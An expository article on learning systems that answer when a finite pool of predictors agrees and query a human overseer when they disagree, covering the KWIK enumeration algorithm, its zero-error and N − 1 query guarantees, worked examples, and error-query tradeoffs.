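# Querying an overseer only when predictors disagree, with and without an always-correct predictor

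## A pool of predictors and an overseer who can be asked

Selective prediction is the part of machine-learning theory that studies systems that may decline to answer. When such a system declines, someone else must answer, usually a person whose time is expensive. One of the simplest designs keeps a finite list of candidate rules for answering questions. When the rules agree, the system gives their shared answer. When they disagree, it asks the person and removes the rules that were wrong. If at least one rule on the list is always right, then for every possible sequence of questions, the system never gives a wrong answer and asks the person fewer times than there were rules at the start.

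Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) gave the setting its usual name, KWIK, from the initials of their paper's title, *Knows What It Knows*. They had reinforcement learning in mind, where a program learns by acting and observing the results. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, trace the older preference for "I don't know" over a mistake to 1988 work on "reliable learning". In AI alignment, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) pointed to KWIK in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* as a precedent for the kind of guarantee they wanted, in which a system eventually makes "zero significant mistakes".

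### Predicting a reviewer

Suppose a company has software that predicts how a human reviewer would answer yes/no questions. The software is powerful but not especially reliable. *Reliable prediction*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, describes the problem as how to use the predictions where they are reliable and ask the human where they are not.

The reviewer is slow and there are many questions, so only a small share of them can be asked. Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* gives an example in which there are 100,000 questions a day, a human has time to answer exactly one, and a single bad prediction makes the day go badly. Under that page's assumptions about how fast the software learns, choosing the one question at random leads to 1,000,000 bad days, so it matters a great deal which questions go to the human.

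A *predictor* is a fixed rule that gives an answer to every question, and the *pool* is the finite set of N predictors the system starts with. Say the reviewer decides on refund requests, and the pool has four members:

- A answers yes if the request comes within 30 days of purchase.
- B answers yes if the item is unopened.
- C answers yes if both conditions hold.
- D answers yes if either holds.

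The *overseer* is the person or process that supplies the true answer when asked, here the reviewer. A *query* is one request to the overseer, after which the system outputs the overseer's answer. An *error* is a wrong answer that the system gives without a query. In this case "true" means "what the reviewer would say", so a query takes time but cannot produce an error.

Now a request arrives for an opened item, ten days after purchase. A and D answer yes and B and C answer no, which makes this a *disputed question*, so the system queries the reviewer. The reviewer says yes, and the system eliminates B and C. The remaining predictors, A and D, are the *survivors* (learning theory calls this set the version space). The next request is for an unopened item, also after ten days. Both survivors answer yes, so the system gives this *unanimous answer* without querying the reviewer.

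An *always-correct predictor* is a pool member that is right on every question in the run, even if it would be wrong on questions that never arrive. A pool that has one is *realizable*. This condition is easy to break. If a reviewer relaxes the 30-day rule in December, they will say yes to an opened item returned that month after 45 days. All four predictors will predict no, so the pool is not realizable.

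In ordinary active learning, the program picks examples for a human to label, and Arbital warns that it may end up asking "weird" questions instead of informative ones. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* therefore proposes giving the system a stream of questions as they naturally arise. The system deals with each question before it sees the next, and decides only whether to ask the overseer about it.

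### What "worst case" means

Theorists imagine an adversary when they want to prove something about every possible stream of questions. The adversary picks the questions one at a time, after watching everything the system has done so far, and also picks which predictor is correct. Li and colleagues set up their model this way, as do Sayedi and colleagues. In a realizable pool, the adversary's only restriction is that some predictor must match all the true answers. A bound that holds against this adversary holds for any permitted stream, since the adversary could have picked that stream.

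If the system uses no randomness, the adversary gains nothing by keeping several candidates for the correct predictor open until the end. An adversary who knows the procedure can work out the whole exchange beforehand and name the correct predictor at the start.

This argument needs no assumptions about probabilities. Future questions need not resemble past ones, and no predictor has to be more likely than another. Taylor and colleagues explain why this matters with an often-told parable about an army classifier that separated Soviet from American tanks by the brightness of the photographs. They add that the Soviets might start disguising their tanks once they learned that the classifier was in use. The data would then depend on the system's own behavior, and any guarantee that relied on new data resembling old data would no longer hold. On a smaller scale, customers adapt their refund requests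 when they learn which wording gets their money back. Li and colleagues similarly wanted a worst-case model because a learning agent's actions affect which situations it encounters next.

The adversary is only a proof device. Using it does not imply that the customers or the predictors intend harm, though a pool could contain some predictors that do.

### The two guarantees

For a pool of N predictors with an always-correct one among them, the system

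- makes zero errors, and
- makes at most N − 1 queries.

Li and colleagues give this result for what they call the enumeration algorithm. The short proof shows that every query eliminates at least one predictor but never the always-correct one.

Neither guarantee depends on the length of the run. A pool of 50 predictors needs at most 49 queries, whether there are a hundred questions or a hundred million. But the bound limits only the total number of queries, not their timing. All 49 could come on the first morning, and a reviewer with time for one a day would then delay the other 48.

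Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with n regular patrons. One is an instigator and another is a peacemaker, and a fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. The task is to predict from the group in the bar whether there will be a fight. The pool has one predictor for each way of assigning the two roles, or n(n − 1) in all. With ten patrons, that is 90 predictors and so at most 89 queries, whereas a system that only memorized answers might have to ask about all 1,024 possible groups.

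The system requires complete agreement rather than a large majority because any surviving predictor might be the always-correct one. If the survivors disagree, any answer the system gives will contradict at least one predictor with a perfect record so far. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) restates a related result that, among classifiers that must never be wrong, the one that answers most often answers exactly when all the remaining candidates agree.

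Access to an overseer would not be enough without the assumption about the pool. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm with access to a mentor either queries constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this by restricting the mentor's policy to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. Assuming a finite pool with an always-correct member is a particularly strong restriction of this kind, and probably too strong for most real uses. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists this assumption among the main problems with KWIK, because hypotheses have to be small enough for the learner to hold and the actual universe is too large.

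### When the system sees the truth

Besides yes/no questions, the KWIK model covers numerical answers, which must fall within a tolerance ε of the truth, and noisy observations, for which it accepts a small probability δ that the whole run fails. MIRI presents it as a game that the learner loses if it gives even one answer outside the tolerance. With yes/no questions and an overseer whose answers contain no noise, ε and δ are unnecessary. The rule that remains, *query-only feedback*, is that the system sees the true answer only for questions it has asked the overseer.

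Much of the later work instead uses *full feedback*, where the system is told the true answer after every question, whether or not it asked. Sayedi and colleagues use this rule, as do Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*. The change is easy to miss, partly because Sayedi and colleagues, in their introduction, describe KWIK itself as if it used full feedback.

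Query-only feedback fits the refund reviewer, because if the system approves a refund by itself, nobody finds out what the reviewer would have said. Full feedback fits cases where the system learns the correct answer even without asking. For example, a bank that lets a fraudulent card payment through may hear about it from the cardholder. Fraud detection is one of the applications Zhang and Chaudhuri have in mind.

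The choice of convention doesn't affect the two guarantees. When the surviving predictors agree and one of them is always correct, their shared answer must be correct, so seeing the truth would eliminate none of them.

The convention starts to matter once the system is allowed to make errors, because it can learn from an error only if it finds out about it. Suppose, adapting an example from Sayedi and colleagues, that the reviewer says yes to exactly one account out of 1,000, and that the pool has one predictor for each account, which says yes to that account alone. A system that must make no errors may have to ask 999 times. If the system sees the true answer after every prediction and is allowed one error, it can answer no until it is wrong. That error identifies the account, so the system makes one error and no queries. Under query-only feedback, the same plan fails because the system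 doesn't learn that it was wrong, and it repeats the error every time that account comes up.

Li and colleagues open with a similar problem in a navigation task. An agent must find the lowest-cost of three routes, and it learns the cost of a stretch of road only by traveling it. After one trip along the middle route, which costs 13, a natural guess about the cost formula fits everything the agent has seen. Under that guess, the other two routes would each cost 14, so the agent keeps to the middle route forever, even though the top route costs 12. An agent that tracked which costs it could determine from its data would have known that the top route's cost was still uncertain, and tried it.

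Several results in this literature therefore depend on full feedback. Zhang and Chaudhuri give an optimal procedure that starts with a set number of permitted errors and subtracts one each time it errs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) includes a procedure that narrows its set of survivors only after a mistake. Neither would work as written if the reviewer's answers stayed unseen. Other work keeps the 2008 convention in harder settings. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021), by Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, drops the always-correct predictor but still gives the learner feedback only when it abstains. They reason that reliable labels exist only where someone has used the expensive process that produces them. The agent that Plaut and colleagues study also learns only from its queries.

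### Why a few errors can be too many

Most of learning theory allows some errors, which is acceptable for most purposes. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, a program that has studied labeled examples will, with high probability, answer accurately on most new examples from the same distribution. A mistake bound limits the number of errors on any sequence, but they can happen at any time. A regret bound guarantees that the program's average shortfall per round, relative to some benchmark, shrinks toward zero.

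All of these leave room for a catastrophic error. A regret bound that grows like the square root of the number of rounds counts as a success, yet over a million rounds it can permit on the order of a thousand errors. Plaut and colleagues argue that nearly all researchers in the field assume, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful. Most online learning algorithms try everything to see what works, which would be unsafe for a surgical robot. Plaut and colleagues score their own agent by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so a very low chance in one round makes the whole score low, however well the agent does in the others.

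Even a highly accurate system makes errors when it answers many questions. Conformal prediction produces sets of plausible answers that contain the truth about 95% of the time, which Taylor and colleagues judge insufficient where even a single error could be highly undesirable. A system that answers 100,000 questions a day and is right 95% of the time gives 5,000 wrong answers a day. One that is right 99.999% of the time still averages one wrong answer a day, and if errors are independent, only about 37% of days have none.

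Whether it is worth querying the overseer to avoid every error depends on how serious an error is. The Halving algorithm follows the majority of the surviving predictors and never queries the overseer. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia prove that it makes at most log₂ N errors when the pool has an always-correct predictor, since each error eliminates at least half of the survivors. With 1,024 predictors, it makes at most 10 errors, while the system that queries the overseer makes at most 1,023 queries. Judged by these upper bounds alone, querying is better if avoiding one error is worth more than about 102 queries. The threshold is a little over 2 queries for a pool of 8 and more than 50,000 for a pool of about a million. If an error means wrongly refusing a twenty-dollar refund, the majority vote may well be the better choice. If an error can't be undone, it is hard to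 see how any number of saved queries would make up for it.

Even this comparison is too favorable to Halving, whose bound holds only with full feedback. If the reviewer's answers are visible only on request, a system that never asks never eliminates any predictors and can repeat the same error indefinitely.

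## Running the procedure, and the proof of its two guarantees

The procedure that queries the overseer on every disputed question does not get stuck in this way, because it learns only from answers it has asked for. The survivors are the whole pool at the start. In the enumeration algorithm of Li and colleagues, the system then handles each question as follows:

1. Collect the survivors' answers to the question and list the different ones.
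2. If the list has one entry, output it. This is the unanimous answer, and the survivors stay as they are.
3. If the list has two or more entries, query the overseer and output the overseer's answer.
4. After a query, delete every survivor whose answer differed from the overseer's.
5. Go on to the next question with the predictors that remain.

Deletion is permanent and doesn't depend on how many predictors gave each answer. If nine remaining predictors answer yes and one answers no, the system queries the overseer, and if the overseer says no, the system deletes all nine.

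Li and colleagues also check for an empty list, which would mean the system has deleted every predictor and the pool was not realizable. With yes/no questions the list never becomes empty, even in an imperfect pool, because a disputed question has remaining predictors on both sides and one side must be right.

### The proof

The always-correct predictor, c, is among the survivors at the start. The system deletes a predictor only if that predictor contradicts the overseer's answer to a query. The overseer's answers and c's are always true, so c never contradicts the overseer and is never deleted.

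When the system answers without a query, all the survivors agree on the answer. Since c is one of them and is always correct, the answer is true. After a query, the system outputs the overseer's answer, which is also true. The system therefore makes zero errors.

The system queries the overseer at most N − 1 times. It queries only when at least two surviving predictors give different answers. Two different answers cannot both be true, so the system deletes at least one predictor after each query, and at most N − q survive after q queries. After N − 1 queries, at most one predictor survives, so no further disagreement is possible.

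The argument about errors depends on having an always-correct predictor, but the limit on queries holds without one. Li and colleagues include this difference in their definition of KWIK, which requires the limit on queries to hold even if the true rule is outside the pool, although the answers may then be wrong.

### A run with five predictors

This example uses a new pool of five predictors, A to E, unrelated to the refund rules. C is always correct. A dash marks a predictor the system has already deleted.

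| Question | A | B | C | D | E | What happens | Survivors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | The system answers yes | A, B, C, D, E |
| Q2 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | Query; the overseer says yes; the system deletes A | B, C, D, E |
| Q3 | – | no | no | yes | yes | Query; the overseer says no; the system deletes D and E | B, C |
| Q4 | – | yes | yes | – | – | The system answers yes | B, C |
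| Q5 | – | yes | no | – | – | Query; the overseer says no; the system deletes B | C |

With five predictors, the system can make at most four queries. This run makes three because the query on Q3 removes two predictors at once. From Q6 on, C is the only predictor left, so the system stops querying the overseer.

The number of queries depends on which predictor is always correct as well as on the questions. If A had been always correct, the overseer would have said no on Q2, and the system would have deleted the other four predictors and finished after a single query.

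### Predicting fights in a bar

The bar example of Li and colleagues shows how the procedure can answer new questions. Suppose a bar has four patrons, Ann, Bob, Carl and Dana. Ann is the instigator and Bob is the peacemaker, but the system is not told this. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to assign the two roles, so the pool has 12 predictors and the limit is 11 queries. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible groups of patrons.

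On the first night, Ann and Carl are in the bar. A predictor predicts a fight if its instigator is one of these two and its peacemaker is one of the other two. Four predictors predict a fight and eight do not, so the system queries the overseer. The overseer answers "fight", and the system deletes the eight that predicted no fight.

The next night only Bob and Dana come. All four surviving predictors have Ann or Carl as the instigator, so they all predict a quiet evening. The system gives that answer without querying the overseer, although it has never seen this group.

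Then Ann and Bob come together. Only the predictor with Ann as instigator and Dana as peacemaker predicts a fight. The overseer says there is none, and the system deletes that predictor. Finally, Carl comes alone. The two remaining predictors with Carl as instigator wrongly predict a fight, and the system deletes both. After three queries, only the correct assignment is left, and the system can answer for all 16 groups.

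A system that only memorized answers might have needed all 16 queries. The procedure needed fewer only because its pool left out some of the possible ways to label the 16 groups "fight" or "no fight". Suppose the pool for four patrons contained a predictor for each of the 65,536 possible labelings. For any group that had not yet appeared, half of the remaining predictors would predict a fight and half would not, so the system would have to query the overseer about every new group, just as a memorizing system would.

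### Duplicates count once

Two predictors that give the same answer to every question are always kept or removed together, so the N in the bound can count only distinct predictors. A pool of 50 that contains ten copies of one rule and no other duplicates has 41 distinct predictors and needs at most 40 queries.

Differences that never come up in the run do not count either. In the refund example, suppose every request arrives within 30 days of purchase. Then A and D always answer yes, and B and C answer yes exactly when the item is unopened. The four predictors behave like two, and one query is enough. The company can't know this before the requests arrive, so it would still have to plan for three queries.

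A program that constructs its own questions can check directly whether two candidates are duplicates. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that searches for a logical formula by trying to build an example on which its current candidate and a second formula differ. If such an example exists, the program asks for its label, which rules out at least one of the two formulas. If none exists, the program drops the second formula without a query.

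### What the system may never find out

The system may still query the overseer after a long period without queries. In the five-predictor run, a million questions like Q4 could arrive before Q5 does. The system can rule out further queries only when one predictor is left, or when all the remaining predictors are duplicates of each other.

The proof also does not show that the system will ever identify the correct predictor. For example, if Q5 never arrives, B and C both remain forever. Sayedi and colleagues write that the algorithm finds the target function with at most N − 1 don't-know answers, but this is true only if the stream contains questions that separate the target from each of its rivals. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, gives a version that stops when one predictor remains, which never happens on some streams.

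This does no harm during the run. Every survivor has matched the truth on all the questions so far, including those the overseer never saw, so B has as good a record as C. It would matter if someone used one of the survivors by itself somewhere else. In the refund example, A and D are still in the pool after the first query, and they differ on unopened items returned after more than 30 days. A company that picked A for its new store might refuse refunds that the reviewer would have granted.

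### The same rule in active learning

Active learning usually aims to find a good predictor to use afterwards, and the same querying rule appeared there fourteen years before KWIK. In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) define a "region of uncertainty" as the set of points where two predictors that fit all the examples so far disagree. Their program draws unlabeled examples, which are easy to get, and requests a label only when an example falls inside the region. The method in their earlier conference paper, *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, also queried only in this region. Like Li and colleagues, they assume that some predictor in the class is perfect and that the labels contain no noise.

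Later researchers named the method CAL after its inventors. Balsubramani points out that CAL and the enumeration algorithm are the same procedure and that the KWIK literature hardly mentions the connection.

The two fields judge the procedure differently, however. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) analyzes a version in which the program can request only a fixed number of labels. Once it has used them all, it stops and returns any one of the surviving predictors, even if they still disagree on some points. The aim is a PAC guarantee for that predictor, which still allows it occasional errors. The refund system sends each of its answers to a customer, so it has to keep following the procedure for as long as requests come in.

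Researchers in active learning consider the rule fairly unambitious. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, calls it "mellow" because a learner following it asks about any point that is at all informative, whereas an "aggressive" learner looks for the most informative points. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) describes it as about the least one could expect of an active learner, since the learner never asks for labels it could infer but doesn't look for useful questions.

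This criticism barely applies to the refund system. The system can't choose which requests arrive, and it can't skip a disputed request in the hope that a later one will be more informative, because the customer is waiting for an answer.

### Pools that are too large to list

In both fields, the steps above require the system to store every surviving predictor and compute its answer to every question. Balsubramani notes that this can take exponential memory, and Sayedi and colleagues note that it can also take exponential time.

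Suppose a reviewer refuses any claim that shows at least one of certain warning signs. The claim form lists 30 signs, and the system has no information about which of them matter to the reviewer. A pool with one predictor for each possible set of signs has 2³⁰ predictors, more than a billion.

Dasgupta describes a way to run CAL without storing the survivors. The system keeps a list of past questions and their answers, and it needs a fitting program that can find a predictor in the pool that matches a given list, if one exists. When a new question arrives, the system runs the fitting program twice, once with the question added to the list as a "yes" and once as a "no". If both runs succeed, the question is disputed. If only one succeeds, the survivors all give that answer.

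Fitting is easy for the warning signs. The program crosses off every sign that appears on an accepted claim, then checks that each refused claim still has at least one sign left. These two passes through the past answers replace a billion predictions. This saves computing time, but it doesn't save the reviewer any time because the number of queries stays the same.

For other pools, fitting is the hard part. Cohn and colleagues wanted to use neural networks, where each setting of the network's weights is a separate rule. They concluded that an exact version is practical only for relatively simple classes of rules, and they discuss approximations that make the region of uncertainty too large or too small. If the region is too large, the system still makes no errors, but some queries delete no predictors, so the N − 1 limit fails. If the region is too small, every query still deletes at least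 one predictor, but the system answers some disputed questions by itself and can be wrong.

Approximating the procedure with a single network, and querying the overseer only when the network's output is close to neither 0 nor 1, can miss part of what the network is supposed to learn. Cohn and colleagues tried this on a task where the network had to recognize points inside either of two triangles. In one case, the first random sample contained no points from the right-hand triangle. The network's output showed no uncertainty there, and after ten rounds of queries the program had still missed that triangle.

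They instead trained two networks on the same labels, one to answer yes as rarely as the labels allowed and the other as often as they allowed, and queried points where the two disagreed. They tested this on an electrical power system, where the overseer was a slow set of equations that determined whether the system was secure. Networks trained on 500 random points and 300 points chosen by this method had an error rate of 5.17%, compared with 5.47% for 800 random points. With 2,000 chosen points instead of 300, the rate was 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for 2,500 random points.

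These gains in average accuracy are modest, and the zero-error guarantee no longer holds. Two networks can agree on a question while a third network that fits all the same labels may disagree with them and be right.

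## How many queries a given pool will need

A system that answers a disputed question without querying the overseer may be right, but it can't guarantee this, because any answer contradicts a surviving predictor that may be the always-correct one. Randomizing the answer doesn't provide a guarantee either, because if the correct answer is no, a system that says yes with probability 1/1000 has that probability of being wrong.

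So every system that guarantees zero errors must query the overseer on every disputed question. It may also query when the surviving predictors agree, but those queries eliminate no predictors, so it has the same survivors as the enumeration algorithm at every step. Given the same questions and the same always-correct predictor, no zero-error system makes fewer queries than the enumeration algorithm.

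A company that finds the queries too expensive would therefore gain nothing from a better zero-error procedure. It needs a pool whose pattern of disagreement requires fewer queries, an easier stream of questions, or permission to make some errors.

### Two pools of 1,024 predictors

The N − 1 limit depends only on the number of predictors, but how they disagree can greatly affect the number of queries needed. Suppose a company identifies each of its 1,024 customer accounts by a string of ten binary digits. In one possible pool, as in the earlier account example, each account has one predictor that says yes to that account alone. Learning theorists call these predictors *singletons*. The adversary presents the accounts one after another, and the reviewer says no each time. Every question is disputed because that account's predictor says yes and the others say no, but the answer eliminates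 only that one predictor. The system makes 1,023 queries before a single predictor is left.

Another pool of the same size consists of *parity functions*. Each predictor has its own subset of the ten positions in the string and says yes if the account has an odd number of 1s in those positions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and so 1,024 predictors. With this pool, every disputed question splits the survivors exactly in half, so the system makes at most ten queries.

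The halves are equal because the survivors form pairs, with one yes and one no in each pair. Two survivors that disagree on the new question must differ at some positions, which one counts and the other ignores. Any survivor can be paired with the predictor made by switching those positions, so that it counts the ones it ignored and ignores the ones it counted. The two original survivors agreed on all the earlier questions, so the switch changes none of the earlier answers, and the result is another survivor. Because those two disagree on the new question, the switch reverses the answer to it.

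The lowest possible worst case for 1,024 distinct predictors is ten queries. The adversary can always let the larger group be right, so no query is certain to eliminate more than half of the remaining predictors. In general, the worst case for N distinct predictors is between log₂ N and N − 1 queries.

Even an infinite pool can need few queries. Balsubramani describes a system that learns a linear formula with n unknown coefficients from noiseless answers. If a new question is a linear combination of earlier ones, the system can calculate the answer from the earlier answers. Otherwise it queries the overseer, which can happen at most n times.

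### Finding the exact worst case

Sayedi and colleagues show that a pool can need all N − 1 queries if, for every group of two or more of its predictors, there is a question on which exactly one member disagrees with all the others. The adversary asks that question, lets the others be right, and repeats this with the remaining group. Their example is a pool of intervals that all start at zero. In the refund example, this could be a pool in which each predictor approves requests up to a different number of days after purchase. In any group of these predictors, only the strictest rejects a request that arrives just after the shortest limit.

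The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since the adversary needs such a question only for the groups that actually come up.

The pool for the 30 warning signs, which has a predictor for each of the 2³⁰ possible sets of signs, also reaches the limit. The adversary starts with a claim that shows all 30 signs, then presents those that show 29, and so on down to those that show only one. The reviewer refuses them all. When each claim arrives, only one remaining predictor would accept it, the one whose set contains exactly the signs that the claim lacks. Each query therefore eliminates one predictor, and the reviewer has to look at 1,073,741,823 claims.

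Zhang and Chaudhuri give a recursion for the exact worst case of any finite pool. They call the result the *extended Littlestone dimension*. The ordinary Littlestone dimension is the largest number of errors that an adversary can force on the best deterministic system that never queries the overseer. The extended version also covers systems that do. If the system may make no errors, it is the largest number of queries that the adversary can force. Write W(V) for this number when the survivors are V. Then

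- W(V) = 0 if V contains one predictor, and
- W(V) = 1 + max W(V[x, y]) otherwise,

where V[x, y] is the set of survivors that answer y to question x, and the maximum covers every disputed question x and both answers y.

Zhang and Chaudhuri illustrate this with four thresholds. Suppose predictor 1 approves refunds during the first week after purchase, predictor 2 during the first two weeks, and so on up to predictor 4. Two survivors need at most one query. Three survivors need at most two, because a query can leave two of them. For all four, the adversary has three disputed questions to choose from:

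| Request arrives in | Survivors if the reviewer says yes | Survivors if the reviewer says no | Most queries, including this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Week 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Week 4 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The adversary can force at most three queries, which equals N − 1. It does this with requests from weeks 2, 3 and 4, in that order, if the reviewer approves them all.

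The original refund pool also has four predictors, so the N − 1 limit is again three, but the recursion gives two. Both kinds of disputed request, an opened item within 30 days and an unopened one after 30 days, split the four predictors two against two. The first query leaves two predictors, which disagree on the other kind of request. A query on that kind leaves one predictor, so the company can plan for two queries instead of three.

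The recursion may be impractical for larger pools, because the number of possible sets of survivors can grow exponentially with N. Pools with a regular structure, such as the thresholds or the parity functions, are easier to analyze by hand.

The recursion also shows how much the number of queries depends on the order of the questions. A system that could choose its own questions would pick the week 3 request, since it halves the pool. With 1,024 thresholds, such a system could find the right one in ten queries by binary search, while a system that takes questions in the order they arrive may need 1,023. With singletons, choosing the questions wouldn't improve the worst case, because any question about an account splits off only one predictor.

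### Trading errors for queries

A system that is allowed to make a few errors can need far fewer queries if it gets full feedback. The ordinary singletons are the extreme case, where allowing one error removes the need for any queries. Sayedi and colleagues prove that some such tradeoff between errors and queries exists for every finite pool with an always-correct predictor.

Suppose the system is allowed one error. On each disputed question, it queries the overseer if at least √N of the surviving predictors are in the minority, and otherwise gives the majority's answer. Before its first error, each query eliminates at least √N predictors, so there can be at most √N queries. If the system makes an error, the minority was right, and fewer than √N predictors are left. From then on the system queries on every disputed question, which takes fewer than √N further queries. The total is at most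 2√N, or about 63 for a pool of 1,000.

Sayedi and colleagues improve this number by comparing the problem with a well-known puzzle. Someone has two eggs and wants to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, they would have to try the floors one by one from the bottom. With two, they can drop the first egg at wide intervals and, if it breaks, use the second to try the floors skipped since the last safe drop, one by one. A broken egg corresponds to an error, and the floors to the predictors.

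Equal intervals are wasteful, because if the first egg breaks late, the person has already used many drops. Making each interval one floor shorter than the last is better. If the first interval is m floors, m drops are enough for m + (m − 1) + … + 1 = m(m + 1)/2 floors, so a building with n floors takes about √(2n) drops, or 45 for 1,000 floors. A system that lowers its threshold for the minority in the same way needs about √(2N) queries.

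With k permitted errors, which correspond to k + 1 eggs, the limit is (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) queries. Suppose the pool has 1,000 predictors and two errors are permitted. The system first queries only when the minority has at least 100 members, which can happen at most ten times. After an error, fewer than 100 predictors are left, and the system lowers the threshold to 10. It then makes at most ten more queries before the next error. After that error, fewer than ten predictors are left, and the system can finish with fewer than ten more queries and no further errors, so 30 queries are enough.

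Zhang and Chaudhuri extend their recursion to this case. For each disputed question, the adversary decides which answer to reveal if the system queries. The system then compares the cost of querying with the cost of guessing that answer, in which case the adversary reveals the opposite one and the system uses up one of its permitted errors. For any pool of N predictors, they show that errors and queries together never exceed the largest t for which 1 + t + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, k + 1) is at most N, where C(t, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from t. For N = 1,000, the two sets of limits are:

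| Permitted errors | Queries (Sayedi and colleagues) | Errors and queries together (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1 | about 45 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 9 | 0, by majority vote | 9 |

For a pool of 1,000 predictors, the Halving algorithm makes at most log₂ N errors, which is just under ten, so a system allowed nine or more errors needs no queries. The formula (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) never falls below about 19 for a pool of this size, so it is too high in these cases.

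Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that a pool of thresholds reaches their limit exactly, so no deterministic procedure can guarantee fewer queries for every pool of 1,000 predictors. On these figures, allowing one error saves more than 950 queries, and allowing a second saves only about 25 more. A company that would pay for 500 queries to avoid one error should therefore allow one error but not two.

The number of queries saved by each permitted error is very different in other pools. With the parity functions, every disputed question halves the number of surviving predictors whether the system queries or guesses, and the adversary can make every guess wrong. Each permitted error therefore saves exactly one query, which is rarely worthwhile because an error is usually worse than a query.

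With the warning signs, allowing some errors can greatly reduce the number of queries. Sayedi and colleagues give a procedure for such pools that never has to list the predictors. The system tracks which signs are known grounds for refusal, which are known to be harmless, and which are undecided. It refuses any claim with a known ground for refusal and accepts any claim with only harmless signs. Otherwise, if the claim has one undecided sign, the system queries the reviewer, whose answer settles that sign. If the claim has two or more, the system refuses it without a query. If that refusal is an error, all the undecided signs on the claim must be harmless, so the error settles at least two signs. With 30 signs, the system makes at most 15 errors, and errors and queries together never exceed 30. A system that must avoid every error may need more than a billion queries for the same pool.

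All of these numbers assume an always-correct predictor, and a system whose best predictor also errs needs a larger allowance.

### Why the saving depends on full feedback

These procedures learn from their errors, so the trade assumes full feedback, as both Balsubramani and Gangrade et al. point out. When the system sees only the answers it asks for, no deterministic procedure (one that uses no randomness) can achieve a similar saving.

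Suppose a deterministic system guarantees at most k errors under query-only feedback, and its pool consists of N singletons. The adversary presents the first account up to 2k + 1 times in a row. If the system never queries, at least k + 1 of its 2k + 1 answers must be the same. The adversary then makes the opposite answer the true one for this account. Either answer could be true because the question is disputed, and the system can't tell which is true because it has received no feedback. The system has therefore made more than k errors, which breaks its guarantee.

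The system must therefore query the overseer during one of the repeats. The overseer says no, which eliminates one predictor, and the adversary moves on to the next account. This continues until one predictor is left, so the system still needs N − 1 queries. With 1,000 singletons and one permitted error, the adversary can force all 999 queries with at most three repeats of each of 999 accounts, or 2,997 questions. Under full feedback, the same pool with one permitted error requires no queries.

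For any finite pool, allowing a deterministic system a fixed number of errors doesn't reduce the worst-case number of queries if the system gets feedback only when it queries. An adversary can take the sequence of questions that forces the most queries from a zero-error system and repeat each question until the system asks the overseer about it.

It matters that questions can recur. If each account came up only once, a system that always said no would make at most one error, even if it never learned of the error. The refund company can't rely on this, because customers come back, and a new request can also split the surviving predictors in exactly the same way as an old one.

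Randomness helps somewhat. Suppose the system queries a random one in ten of the disputed questions and answers no to the rest. On the account where the true answer is yes, it makes nine errors on average before a query reveals the answer, if that account comes up often enough. In a stream of 2,997 questions, it makes at most about 300 queries on average, compared with 999 for the deterministic system. But an adversary with more time can still repeat each account until the system queries it. Gangrade and colleagues use random queries on disputed questions in a harder setting, and their limits on errors and excess queries also depend on the length of the run.

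### Questions in random order

Real customers rarely send their requests in the worst possible order. If the questions come independently from a fixed distribution, the expected number of queries can be much lower than in the worst case. If this assumption is false, the system may need more queries, but it still makes no errors and the N − 1 limit still holds.

In a pool of thresholds, each predictor approves refunds up to a different number of days. A request can be disputed only if it is closer to the reviewer's true limit than every earlier request on the same side of it. Among the first t requests, at most one is the closest from below and one the closest from above. Since the order is random, the chance that the latest request is one of these two is at most 2/t. Over a million requests, this adds up to at most 29 queries on average, however many thresholds the pool contains. Random order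 helps much less with singletons. If each of 1,024 accounts is equally likely to be the correct one, it will on average come up about halfway through the list, after about 512 queries.

Random order also affects when the queries come. The reviewer can expect to be busy at first and then mostly idle, whereas an adversary can save its disputed questions for as long as it likes. Balsubramani quotes a result for random questions and a pool of N predictors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that the next question is disputed after m questions is at most (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. For a pool of 1,000 and δ = 1%, that chance is below about 0.7% after 100,000 questions.

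Researchers in active learning use the *disagreement coefficient* to measure how much random order helps a particular pool. They take all the predictors that differ from the always-correct one on at most a share r of the questions, find the share of questions on which these predictors are not unanimous, and divide it by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio for any r. It is high if predictors that are each wrong on only a few questions can together disagree on many.

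For thresholds with evenly spread requests, the coefficient is 2, because predictors whose limits are off by at most r disagree only in a strip of width 2r around the true limit. It is also about 2 for the parity functions. Any two of the 1,024 singletons differ on only two accounts, but for every account there is some pair that disagrees on it, so their coefficient is 1,024/2 = 512.

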